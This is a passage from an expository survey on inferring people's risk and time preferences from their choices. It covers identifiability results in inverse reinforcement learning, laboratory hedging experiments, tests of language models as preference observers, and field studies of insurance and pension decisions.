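The added terms add an amount in advance for the situation an action is likely to lead to and subtract an amount for the situation the person is already in. Over time these amounts cancel, leaving a constant that the person's choices can't affect.

If a traveller always leaves early for the airport, they may value catching the flight, or they may value leaving early for its own sake, by exactly as much as it improves their chance of catching the flight in current traffic. Both explanations fit the traveller's choices equally well until a new rail line makes the journey reliable. A traveller who values catching the flight would then start leaving later, while one who values leaving early would not.

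The remaining ambiguity depends on the behavioural model, the observer's assumption about how goals turn into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) identify which goals remain indistinguishable under the three most common models, which assume either perfect choice or particular forms of noise. They also examine how wrong a model can be before it misleads the observer, because no realistic model of a person will be completely right. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors about goals, although better models reduced them.

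One likely mistake in most models is to assume exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychological experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. Under this rule, a reward $t$ periods away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ measures impatience, so the first periods of delay reduce its value the most.

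Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Joining costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 in the next period, and the benefits are worth 30 in the period after that. If $k$ is 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

One period later, when the membership is already paid for, going to the gym is worth $-16+30/2=-1$. Going home is worth 0, so the person goes home.

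Like the gym membership, hedges such as pensions and vaccinations require a sacrifice now for a benefit later, although joining the gym isn't itself a hedge because the example involves no luck. Someone who sees the unused membership cannot easily say what its owner wants, because the owner wanted to exercise when they joined and to stay at home when the time came. There are therefore several ways to define the best plan for such a person. Exponential discounting is the only rule that never produces these reversals.

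Skalse and Abate prove that if people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information for any algorithm to identify the policy that would be best for them, even with unlimited observations. An AI system trained on what people do could therefore predict very accurately that they will skip the gym and still be unable to determine whether it should remind them to go.

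### What extra information can settle

These results assume that the observer has nothing except choices, or knows nothing about how people plan. Real observers usually know more. The table shows how four customers who make the same hedge would respond to a higher price, or to being persuaded that the chance of loss is 5%:

| Customer | Believed chance of loss | γ | Cover at 6 cents | Cover at 7 cents | Cover at 6 cents after accepting a 5% chance |
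|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original customer | 5% | 0.85 | 60% | 32% | 60% |
| Cautious optimist | 4% | 1.87 | 60% | 47% | 81% |
| Bolder pessimist | 5.5% | 0.41 | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| Customer who values money 26% more after a loss | 4% | 0.85 | 60% | 32% | 100% |

A change in price distinguishes the optimist and the pessimist from the original customer. With the right formula for utility, an observer could work out both belief and γ from the two purchases. But the customer who values money more after a loss makes the same purchase as the original customer at 7 cents, and would at any other price.

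Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an experimenter can freely change what each action leads to, and the person always chooses perfectly, a small number of experiments reveals the person's goals as fully as is theoretically possible. Only the units and zero point of the scale that measures those goals remain undetermined, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rawat and Rust cite a related proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Neither result helps when we don't know how the person turns goals into choices, because a fixed script covering every environment could produce the same choices whatever the goals.

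Knowing the odds separates all four customers, provided they accept the stated figure as their own belief. This is why researchers state the odds in laboratory gambles. Ordinary news doesn't separate the customers in this way. If the original customer and the one who values money more after a loss both heard that burglaries had doubled, and both doubled the odds they had in mind, they would still buy the same amount of cover as each other. In field studies, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies, but this is a guess.

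An observer can also ask customers to estimate the chance of loss, which would distinguish the original customer from the one with the same γ and a lower estimate. According to Baccelli, the economist Robert Nau thinks that beliefs can be learned only from what people say. The economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in people's ability to influence what happens. For instance, a homeowner can fit a smoke alarm as well as buy insurance. The rival description must then fit the odds both with and without the alarm, and if there are only two outcomes, the only rescaling that can do this is a change of units.

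Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. In 2019, however, Baccelli concluded that, under certain assumptions, choices can reveal the beliefs of people who don't follow expected utility, even if those people can't influence what happens. Direct answers can also be unreliable, because people may lie or may never have thought of a number.

Data on other people give the observer a starting point. If most customers in a town believe the chance is close to 5%, this one probably does too. But other people's choices are ambiguous in the same way, so adding more of them doesn't help by itself. The most useful data come from people whose goals are already clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, which let them infer what the players believed about how serve direction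 affects their chances. An observer might learn common mistakes from such cases and look for them in other decisions, such as choosing insurance, if people make the same mistakes in both settings.

Modest assumptions about rationality can rule out the strangest explanations of people's choices. Assuming that people usually prefer better options to worse ones, for example, rules out a customer who reliably works against their own goal. Economists often also fix the value of one option in each situation. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, the researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero, which let them measure what each further chapter was worth to readers. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict what people would do under new conditions.

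### Who needs the true explanation

A company can predict people's choices, and charge them accordingly, without knowing what they value. An insurer that sells cover at 6 cents to people whose circumstances haven't changed doesn't need to know which of the four customers it is dealing with, because all four buy 60%. Even the empty explanation, in which the customer wants nothing and follows a script, predicts this correctly if the script is accurate.

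Some predictions about new circumstances are also safe, because Rawat and Rust cite proofs that they come out the same under every explanation that fits past behaviour. Many others depend on which explanation is correct, and attempts to influence people often create new circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system may show someone a manipulative advert, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. The purchase would fit equally well with the advert having overridden what they wanted.

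The effect of honest persuasion also depends on which explanation of a person's choices is correct. Suppose the insurer sends a leaflet to the cautious optimist and the bolder pessimist, who have identical purchase records, and both come to believe its accurate figure of 5%. The optimist will raise their cover from 60% to 81%, and the pessimist will cut theirs from 60% to 25%.

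## Laboratory experiments: recovering preferences from observed choices

In a laboratory, researchers can tell people the odds and pay out accordingly, so an observer doesn't have to guess what chance of loss someone had in mind. Researchers must still find out whether people's choices fit any stable preference, and how much of that preference an AI system can infer from a limited number of choices.

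### Fifty hedges per person

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, 93 students and staff at Berkeley made partial hedges. In each of 50 rounds, a participant clicked on a point along a sloping line on a screen. Each point stood for a split of tokens between two accounts, and the slope set how many tokens the participant gave up in one account to get one more in the other. The computer then picked one account at random, with odds the participant knew, and only the tokens in that account counted. Putting equal numbers of tokens in both accounts gave complete protection, while putting them all in one account gave none. At the end, the computer drew one round at random and paid 50 cents for each token earned in it, an average of about $19.

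Choi and colleagues first checked whether each person's choices contradicted one another. Suppose someone has $60 to spend, and tokens cost $1 in account A and $2 in account B. They buy 10 tokens in A and 25 in B, although 25 in A and 10 in B would have cost only $45. In a later round the prices swap, and they buy 25 in A and 10 in B, although their first purchase would have cost only $45. If they prefer more tokens to fewer, no stable preference can explain both choices.

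The usual score for such contradictions runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions. A score of 0.95 means the contradictions disappear if the observer ignores every alternative that would have saved the person less than 5% of their budget. The two purchases above would score 0.75.

For comparison, the researchers simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. Over 50 rounds, they scored 0.60 on average, and only 12 scored above 0.9. Most real participants were close to perfectly consistent, and only nine scored below 0.80. But the test needs many choices. With 10 rounds instead of 50, about half of the random choosers scored above 0.9, and a fifth never contradicted themselves. An observer who has seen only ten of someone's hedged decisions could easily mistake carelessness for a settled preference.

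Choi and colleagues then estimated what each person wanted. Expected utility fitted badly, because many people split their tokens equally whenever the two prices were similar. The researchers therefore added a second number, α (alpha), for disappointment aversion, which is the extra weight a person gives to the worse outcome. With even odds, the value of a split is

$$V=\frac{\alpha\,u(\text{worse})+u(\text{better})}{1+\alpha}$$

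where $u$ has the same shape as in the insurance example and depends on γ. If α is 1, this is ordinary expected utility. If α is 1.18, the median in the sessions with even odds, complete protection remains the best choice until one account costs 18% more than the other.

For each person, the researchers looked for the α and γ whose predicted splits came closest to the 50 that person made. They did this for 80 people, leaving out the nine least consistent and four who followed rules that the formula couldn't represent. Three of those four nearly always kept at least ten tokens in each account and put the rest into the cheaper one, which is an understandable way to hedge. Of the 80, 56 had an α above 1. The median γ was 0.48, and the middle 90% of values ranged from 0.05 to 3.8. People with a high γ were no more likely than others to have a high α.

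The second number helps with Rabin's problem, that noticeable caution about small sums seems to imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning or losing a fraction $h$ of their wealth. The share of their wealth they would pay to avoid this gamble is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}\,h+\gamma\,\frac{2\alpha}{(\alpha+1)^2}\,h^2$$

When $h$ is small, $h^2$ is tiny, so α accounts for nearly all the caution. Someone with $20,000 and the median values from the even-odds sessions (α = 1.18, γ = 0.44) would pay about $17 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $200, and about $2,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. An observer who knew only about the $17 and assumed expected utility would infer a γ of about 17 and predict that this person would pay over $9,500 to avoid the larger gamble.

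Two numbers still don't describe everyone. For the participant who was bold when prices were far apart and extremely cautious when they were close, the best fit was an α of 1.04 and a γ of 0.08, which left the cautious choices largely unexplained. The researchers also used all 50 choices to fit each person's numbers, so the good fit for most people shows that two numbers can summarise a person's hedges, but not how well they would predict the next one.

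### Learning a traveller's tastes from five choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) have a language model infer a simulated user's preferences from their choices. The model plays a booking assistant and recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight they prefer, and after five rounds the assistant should have some idea of the user's tastes. For each of the four features, the user has a strong or weak preference for more of it, a strong or weak preference for less, or no preference. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preference on any feature.

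Nothing about these flights is uncertain, so the user is making tradeoffs between known outcomes, not hedging. The set-up let the researchers calculate how well an ideal observer would do. Their exact Bayesian observer first treats all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and recommends the flight that suits the remaining users best on average.

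The researchers tested each observer on 100 new sets of three flights after every round:

| Observer | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
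| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian observer's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian observer | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models hardly improved after the first round, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor playing 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that such models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. People did poorly too, although they played with only 48 of the 624 users.

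The model was trained on ten five-round conversations for each user to reproduce what the assistant had said. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user really wanted. In the other, it gave the Bayesian observer's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the guesses worked better because they always followed from the evidence. After one round, the user's choices weren't enough to identify the correct answer reliably, so a model trained on correct answers was partly learning to copy answers it couldn't have inferred.

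The training also improved the models' performance on other tasks. Training on the guesses about flights alone raised Gemma's accuracy after the final round from 37% to 66% on simulated hotel choices, and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real product descriptions.

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 real people to state their preferences about flights and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. The trained models and the exact Bayesian observer did much worse than with simulated users, because people's choices often didn't match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start, since most people like cheap flights, but they learned nothing more about the individual. Models trained on the guesses improved from round to round and did better than the exact Bayesian observer. That observer assumes every choice fits the person's preferences, so a single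 careless click can make it permanently rule out the true ones.

Later work has examined why a model may fail to use what it has learned about a user. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The calculated choice was generally better than the models' own recommendations. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. Seven open models saw up to 50 ratings by a simulated viewer, with the film titles hidden, and had to identify which of four types the viewer was. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how the viewer would rate another film.

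Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, re-examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They confirmed the advantage of training on guesses, finding that Gemma agreed with the exact observer 84% of the time after this training, compared with 69% after training on correct answers. They could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. When they copied these estimates from the guess-trained model into the other, the other agreed with the exact observer more often, but still less often than the guess-trained model. Training on guesses had therefore improved both the model's estimates of the user's preferences and its use of them.

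Newer systems have superseded all the language models in these three studies, so the scores reported there are a poor guide to what current models can do without special training.

### AI observers of partial hedges

The closest test of AI on partial hedges uses the task from Choi and colleagues. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) simulated investors who each had a known γ and α and always chose the best split for those values between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The April 2026 version of the paper tests GPT-5 and Gemini and Claude models from around the same time. Each model saw between 0 and 125 of an investor's past splits, with the prices, then recommended splits for that investor at 25 new sets of prices. The researchers didn't tell the models what formula the investors followed.

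For an investor with typical preferences, GPT-5's recommendations after five past splits were on average less than 5% away from the best ones, and 120 more splits did not improve them further. With no past splits, it recommended whatever had the highest average return.

Kim and colleagues also estimated the γ and α that best explain the recommendations. As GPT-5 saw more of the typical investor's choices, the implied γ moved towards the true value, but the implied α stayed close to 1, the value for an investor with no special dislike of the worse outcome. This is a serious problem for an adviser on insurance or pensions, because α determines how much protection people want when the stakes are small or the prices are close.

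Some of GPT-5's mistakes were stranger. Given only one choice made by an investor with a low γ, it sometimes recommended putting nearly everything into the more expensive account. No sensible investor would do this, since both accounts were equally likely to pay. Given 25 or more choices made by a disappointment-averse investor with a low γ, it recommended a nearly even split over a wide range of prices, which was more hedging than the investor wanted.

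Other systems did better than GPT-5. Claude recovered both numbers across most of the range of preferences, while Gemini improved most for investors with strong disappointment aversion. Three standard machine-learning methods, which learned only from the past splits, improved steadily for almost every type of investor. The choices therefore contained information that GPT-5 failed to use. However, these comparisons measure how much each system improved between 5 and 125 choices, and a system that is already accurate after 5 has less room to improve.

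The simulated investors' preferences were also easier to infer than people's, because the investors never made mistakes and two numbers described them completely. The Berkeley participants who always kept ten tokens in each account would have been a harder test.

### Expecting people to be too sensible

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks from psychology to examine how five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predict people will choose.

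In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems. Choosing the safer gamble is often like buying an all-or-nothing hedge, because it gives up a chance at a high payoff to avoid a low one. The models received no information about the people except, in one variation, a demographic profile, so the task tested how well the models could predict people in general.

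People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher average payoff". When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would follow this rule much more closely than they did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants chose.

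Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were consistent with sometimes using the probabilities and sometimes ignoring them completely.

In the second task, the models instead inferred preferences from choices, and no luck was involved. They ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes a red sweet when they could have had a blue one and a green one probably likes red more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with that of a model that assumes rational choice. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, and the chooser had to pick the least bad option, its correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87.

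These high figures show that GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, but not that either was right, because there was no real chooser whose preferences the researchers could check. Liu and colleagues point out that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. An AI system may therefore seem to understand a person's choices, and other people may agree with it, when all of them have mistaken an error for a preference.

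These models are also out of date. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* studied newer models and found that the leading reasoning models make nearly rational choices between gambles. But a model's own choices don't establish how it predicts people will choose.

### Guessing from demographics or from text

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested what an observer can infer with no choices to go on. They gave two OpenAI models the age, gender, education, income and city of each person in four existing surveys, and asked the models to answer nine or ten lottery questions as that person would. From the real and simulated answers they then estimated average risk aversion:

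| City | People | Real γ | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka (mostly taxi drivers) | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The errors are large in practical terms. One Sydney question involved an even chance of 50 cents or $20. Someone with the real average γ would value this gamble at about $7.30, but someone with GPT-4o's average would value it at about $1.70. Prompts in Chinese made the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing worse, although most of the original answers there were in Chinese. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

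GPT-4o therefore overestimated people's caution in these surveys, whereas in the experiment by Liu and colleagues it expected them to follow the average payoff more closely than they did. The same model's errors can go in different directions depending on the questions and prompts, so one fixed adjustment cannot correct them. Comparing averages also reveals little about individuals, because a model could match a city's average exactly and still be unable to tell its cautious residents from its bold ones.

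The life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 much richer text but, in its main version, no information about the person whose choice it was trying to match. The experiment deliberately involved no hedging. Economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but this requires workers to judge small risks of death, which people do badly. A completed life story avoids this problem because it states how long its subject lived.

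The researchers started with 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death (60 to 90). Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. They excluded people who rushed and tried to screen out answers written by AI.

They estimated how strongly income and length of life each affected the choice between two stories, then divided one effect by the other to recover the tradeoff between them. Using a ratio makes the result robust to some careless answers. If a fifth of respondents answered at random, both effects would shrink by a fifth and the ratio would stay the same.

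When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, it responded to length of life 1.84 times as strongly as people did, and to income 1.27 times as strongly. Its answers therefore implied a value for a longer life about 45% above the human one (1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45). When it reasoned first, the two figures were 2.02 and 0.89, so the implied value was more than double the human one. The older GPT-4o predicted individual choices less well than GPT-5.4, but its implied value for a longer life was within about 5% of the human one. That estimate has a sizeable margin of error.

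A language model may do well on such a test because the results were in its training data. To rule this out, Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's answers before publishing the survey or its findings. The model could still draw on everything else people have written about good and bad lives, which is the source of knowledge the researchers wanted to test. They also compared how people and the model valued the 28 basic stories, including the family lives, careers and friendships in them. The model's quick answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the human values, and its reasoned answers for 58%.

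The model captured much less about individuals. After allowing for careless answers, the researchers estimate that 80% of people agree on the better life in an average pair, and that the quick answers matched the majority's favourite 86% of the time. A model can therefore predict many people's choices without any information about them, but it will be wrong about the 20% who prefer the other life.

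Adding each respondent's demographics and attitudes did little to help the model find this minority. The correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's choices rose slightly for quick answers, from 0.33 to 0.36, but fell for reasoned answers, from 0.36 to 0.33. GPT-5.4 changed many of its answers when given these details, but mostly not in the right direction.

### What each observer had to work with

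These experiments gave their observers very different material, and only some of it concerned hedges:

| Experiment | What the observer had | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 50 splits by each real person | Partial hedges |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 125 splits by a simulated investor | Partial hedges |
| Qiu and colleagues | Up to five choices by a simulated or real traveller | Sure tradeoffs |
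| Liu and colleagues, gambles | The odds and payoffs | Gambles, some like all-or-nothing hedges |
| Liu and colleagues, sweets and shocks | Single choices by an imagined person | Sure tradeoffs |
| Song and colleagues | Demographics, and the odds and payoffs | Gambles, some like all-or-nothing hedges |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | Life stories, sometimes with demographics and attitudes | Sure tradeoffs |

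A person's own past choices were the most useful material for learning about them. Given these choices, trained models improved from one round to the next, even with real travellers, and Claude recovered both numbers describing an investor's preferences. Demographics gave poor estimates of average caution in the four cities and added little to the life stories. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense because two people of the same age and income can want very different things.

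The two experiments on partial hedges would be straightforward to combine. Choi and colleagues studied real people but had no AI observer, while Kim and colleagues tested AI observers on investors who never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that their method also works for a real client whose preferences nobody knows, since a firm can show the model some of the client's past choices and check its recommendations against the rest.

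## Field studies of insurance, pension and health-protection choices

Insurers and employers keep records of real hedges that customers made with their own money. Economists using statistical models, rather than AI systems, have done the most to infer preferences from these records, though their approach is close to inverse reinforcement learning. Because nobody told the customers the odds, the economists must also estimate how likely each customer thought a loss was.

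### Car insurance in Israel

*Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) covers all 105,800 people who took out a first policy with an Israeli car insurer between November 1994 and October 1999. The average customer could pay about $906 a year for a policy with a "regular" deductible of $453, or about $961 for one with a "low" deductible of $272. About 81% of customers chose the regular deductible and 18% the low one. The insurer also offered two higher deductibles, but only 1% of customers chose them, and salespeople may not have mentioned them regularly.

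The low deductible costs about $55 more and saves about $181 on each claim. It therefore pays for itself, on average, for a driver who makes more than 0.3 claims a year. The average customer made 0.245. A driver who expects fewer than 0.3 claims needs some dislike of risk to buy the low deductible, and Cohen and Einav's model gives the minimum amount:

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\bar d}\left(\frac{\Delta p}{\lambda\,\Delta d}-1\right)$$

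Here $\Delta p$ is the extra premium, $\Delta d$ the reduction in the deductible, $\bar d$ the average of the two deductibles, and λ (lambda) the number of claims the driver expects in a year. The result, $r$, measures caution about sums of money, and multiplying it by a person's wealth gives γ. A coin toss makes it easier to picture. At the average customer's prices, the formula gives these thresholds:

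| Claims the driver expects per year | Least cautious driver who would buy the low deductible |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Would risk losing at most $78 for an even chance of winning $100 |
| 0.20 | Would risk losing at most $88 |
| 0.245 | Would risk losing at most $94 |
| 0.30 or more | Doesn't mind risk at all |

The same insurance purchase can come from a careful driver who hates risk or from an accident-prone driver who is indifferent to it. The insurer's records show how many claims each customer made, but that number is a poor guide to how many the customer expected, because someone with one claim may drive badly or may have been unlucky.

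Cohen and Einav dealt with this by looking at the whole population. They assumed that each driver knows their own claim rate and has accidents at random at that rate. If all drivers had the same rate of 0.245 claims a year, about 2.3% would make exactly two claims in a year. If more drivers than that make two claims, some must be riskier than others, and the size of the excess shows how widely the rates vary.

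The choice of deductible then provides the missing information about caution. If drivers differed only in accident risk, those with several claims would choose the low deductible far more often than those with none. The weaker this link is, the more of the variation in choices Cohen and Einav attribute to differences in caution. Customers with the low deductible did make more claims (0.309 a year, compared with 0.232 for those with the regular deductible), but Cohen and Einav found that differences in caution mattered more than differences in risk. It also helped that the insurer changed its pricing rules several times, so similar drivers were offered different menus.

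The estimated spread was enormous:

| Customer | Most they would risk losing for an even chance of winning $100 | γ, if wealth is one year's average income |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $99.74 | 0.4 |
| More cautious than 75% of customers | $97.14 | 4 |
| More cautious than 90% | $78.34 | 39 |
| More cautious than 95% | $49.37 | 143 |
| Customer with the average $r$ | $56.05 | 97 |

Most customers were almost indifferent to a gamble of this size, but a minority strongly disliked it. An observer who assumed that every customer had average risk aversion would misjudge nearly all of them.

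The exact figures depend on the shape that Cohen and Einav assumed for the distribution. More than four-fifths of customers turned down the low deductible, which puts only an upper limit on their caution, so the records contain little direct information about the median customer. As a check, the researchers assumed that everyone was as willing to take risks as their choices allowed. They treated customers with the regular deductible as indifferent to risk, and those with the low one as only just cautious enough to buy it. Even then, a customer with the average $r$ would have risked losing no more than $88.50 to win $100.

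The estimates also assume that an accident costs the driver only the deductible. If the lost time and the trouble of arranging repairs are as bad for the driver as losing the average deductible a second time, every estimate of $r$ should be half as large. Overconfidence biases the estimates downward, because drivers who wrongly think they will never crash buy less cover and so appear less risk-averse than they are.

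An insurer can profit from such estimates without knowing how cautious any one customer is. Cohen and Einav calculated that offering the average customer the low deductible earned the company about $1.05 extra per policy, and that a less generous version at the same price would have earned about $1.87.

### Caution or exaggerated odds?

Claims were fairly common among the Israeli drivers. Many other hedges protect against much rarer events, and people may treat small chances as if they were larger. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) looked for this habit among 4,170 American households that had each chosen separate deductibles for car collisions, other damage to the car, and the home, all from the same insurer.

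The researchers first predicted each household's chance of making a claim, using more than a million yearly records for car insurance and more than a million for home insurance. The predicted chances averaged 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other car damage and 8.4% for the home. The researchers then estimated both a level of risk aversion and a curve relating the predicted chance to the chance households seemed to act on. In the best-fitting version of the model, households treated a 2% chance of a claim as if it were 8%, a 5% chance as 11%, and a 10% chance as 16%.

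A single choice between two deductibles could not have separated the two explanations, but these menus had at least three options. Suppose two households each face a 5% chance of a claim, and each would pay $50 to cut their deductible from $1,000 to $500. One weighs the chance correctly but dislikes risk. The other is indifferent to risk but treats 5% as 10%. If the cautious household has constant absolute risk aversion, the two differ in what else they would pay for:

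| Protection | Cautious household | Household that treats 5% as 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Cutting it further, from $500 to $250 | $18 | $25 |
| Removing a 5% chance of losing $10,000 | About $7,000 | $1,000 |

The household that exaggerates the odds always pays twice the average value of the protection. The cautious household also pays twice the average value for the first cut, but only about 1.4 times for the second, because the remaining loss is smaller and worries it less. We can therefore tell which explanation is closer to the truth from how much people would pay for the second cut.

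As the last row shows, someone who attributed the $50 entirely to risk aversion would predict an absurd level of caution about large losses, the problem Rabin identified. Barseghyan and colleagues found some ordinary risk aversion, but the exaggerated odds generally had a larger effect on choices.

Disappointment aversion improved the fit in the Berkeley experiment, but it cannot explain the curve by itself. In that experiment, α multiplies the odds of the worse outcome. No single α fits the curve, because turning 2% into 8% requires an α of about 4.3, while turning 10% into 16% requires only about 1.7.

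A household could have either of two reasons for acting as if a 2% chance were 8%. It may know that the chance is 2% and still give it extra weight, which economists call probability weighting, or it may believe that the chance is 8%. The two cases look identical in these insurance records, but only the mistaken household would have a reason to buy less cover after learning the correct odds.

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, propose a test that uses two policies, such as one for a car and one for a home. In the standard theory of probability weighting, people give the most extra weight to the worst outcome. If each loss has a 9.1% chance, the paper's weighting curve gives a weight of about 15% to the loss with the larger deductible and only about 4% to the other.

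A household with this habit will tend to choose equal deductibles, because it has a strong reason to lower its car deductible until it matches the home deductible and a much weaker reason to lower it further. A household that simply believes each chance is 15% doesn't have this tendency.

In simulations of 5,000 customers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 when customers used probability weighting and 0.05 when they had mistaken beliefs. The researchers tried the test only on simulated customers. Real customers might also pick matching deductibles because it is simpler, which could look like probability weighting in the test.

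The distinction also affects what counts as serving the customer well. In their 2018 survey of field research, Barseghyan and colleagues point out that if people overestimate a risk, someone has to decide whether to judge their welfare by their beliefs or by the real odds. An AI adviser that copied a customer's past purchases would be using the customer's beliefs, even when they were mistaken.

### From one kind of hedge to another

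If caution is a stable part of a person's character, an observer should be able to predict how someone invests their pension from how they insure their car. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, using data on 12,752 American employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Each employee had chosen how much insurance to buy in five areas (medical care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability) and how much of their pension contributions to put into low-risk funds.

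Alcoa had introduced new benefits in 2004, so most of the insurance choices were new. The options within each type of insurance differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. For employees who also covered family members, for example, the deductible ranged from zero in the safest medical plan to $3,000 in the riskiest. Even the choice of medical plan therefore showed how cautious employees were about bills, not how much they would give up for better health.

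Einav and colleagues ranked the employees from boldest to most cautious on each choice, then measured how well one ranking predicted another. For comparison, they tried predicting each choice from the employee's age, sex, race, pay, type of job, years at the company and whether they covered only themselves. The table shows the share of the variation in each choice that the different kinds of information accounted for:

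| Choice to predict | Other five choices | Other choices, without the most closely related one | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Drug insurance | 24.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Dental insurance | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Short-term disability | 37.4% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Long-term disability | 36.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Pension | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

A person's other hedging choices were at least four times as informative about their insurance choices as their demographics were. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that past choices are the best way to learn about an individual. But much of the advantage came from pairs of nearly identical decisions. When the choice about the other disability policy was left out, the remaining choices accounted for only about 5–6% of the variation in disability cover.

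Employees' caution in their pension choices was almost unrelated to their caution in insurance, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.06 for each type of insurance. Age and pay together predicted an employee's pension choice better than all five insurance choices together. This may be partly because employees close to retirement have good reason to take less risk with a pension, whatever their temperament.

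The link was slightly stronger among people who seemed to pay more attention to their investments. For example, the correlation between medical insurance and pension choices was 0.08 among employees who had adjusted their pension investments during the year, and 0.05 among the rest.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that people's attitudes change from one decision to the next. Suppose one policy is so cheap that everyone except the boldest person buys full cover, and another is so expensive that only the most cautious person does. The two choices will be almost uncorrelated, even if each person has the same attitude to both risks. People may also choose their hedges together, so someone who has taken a large risk with their pension may want more insurance because of it.

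Einav and colleagues therefore tried a second approach, working out the range of risk aversion that could explain each choice and counting the employees whose six ranges overlapped. About 30% had overlapping ranges. That figure is generous because the researchers adjusted the apparent size of the risk separately for each type of choice, using the factors that made the most people look consistent. Each adjustment was the same for all employees, as if everyone underestimated the cost of disability by the same factor.

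Without these adjustments, the share fell to about 5% according to the paper's text, or 8% in its table. So for more than nine in ten employees, no single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices if they judged the risks correctly. Adjusting the pension alone raised the share to 28%, which again shows how much that decision differed from the other five.

Some employees also passed the test without revealing much. Anyone who always takes the safest option passes, since extreme caution explains every choice. About 5% of employees did this for all six decisions, and 26% did it for the five insurance decisions. Under the adjusted test, 38% of employees were consistent across those five decisions, so only about 12% passed with any other pattern of choices.

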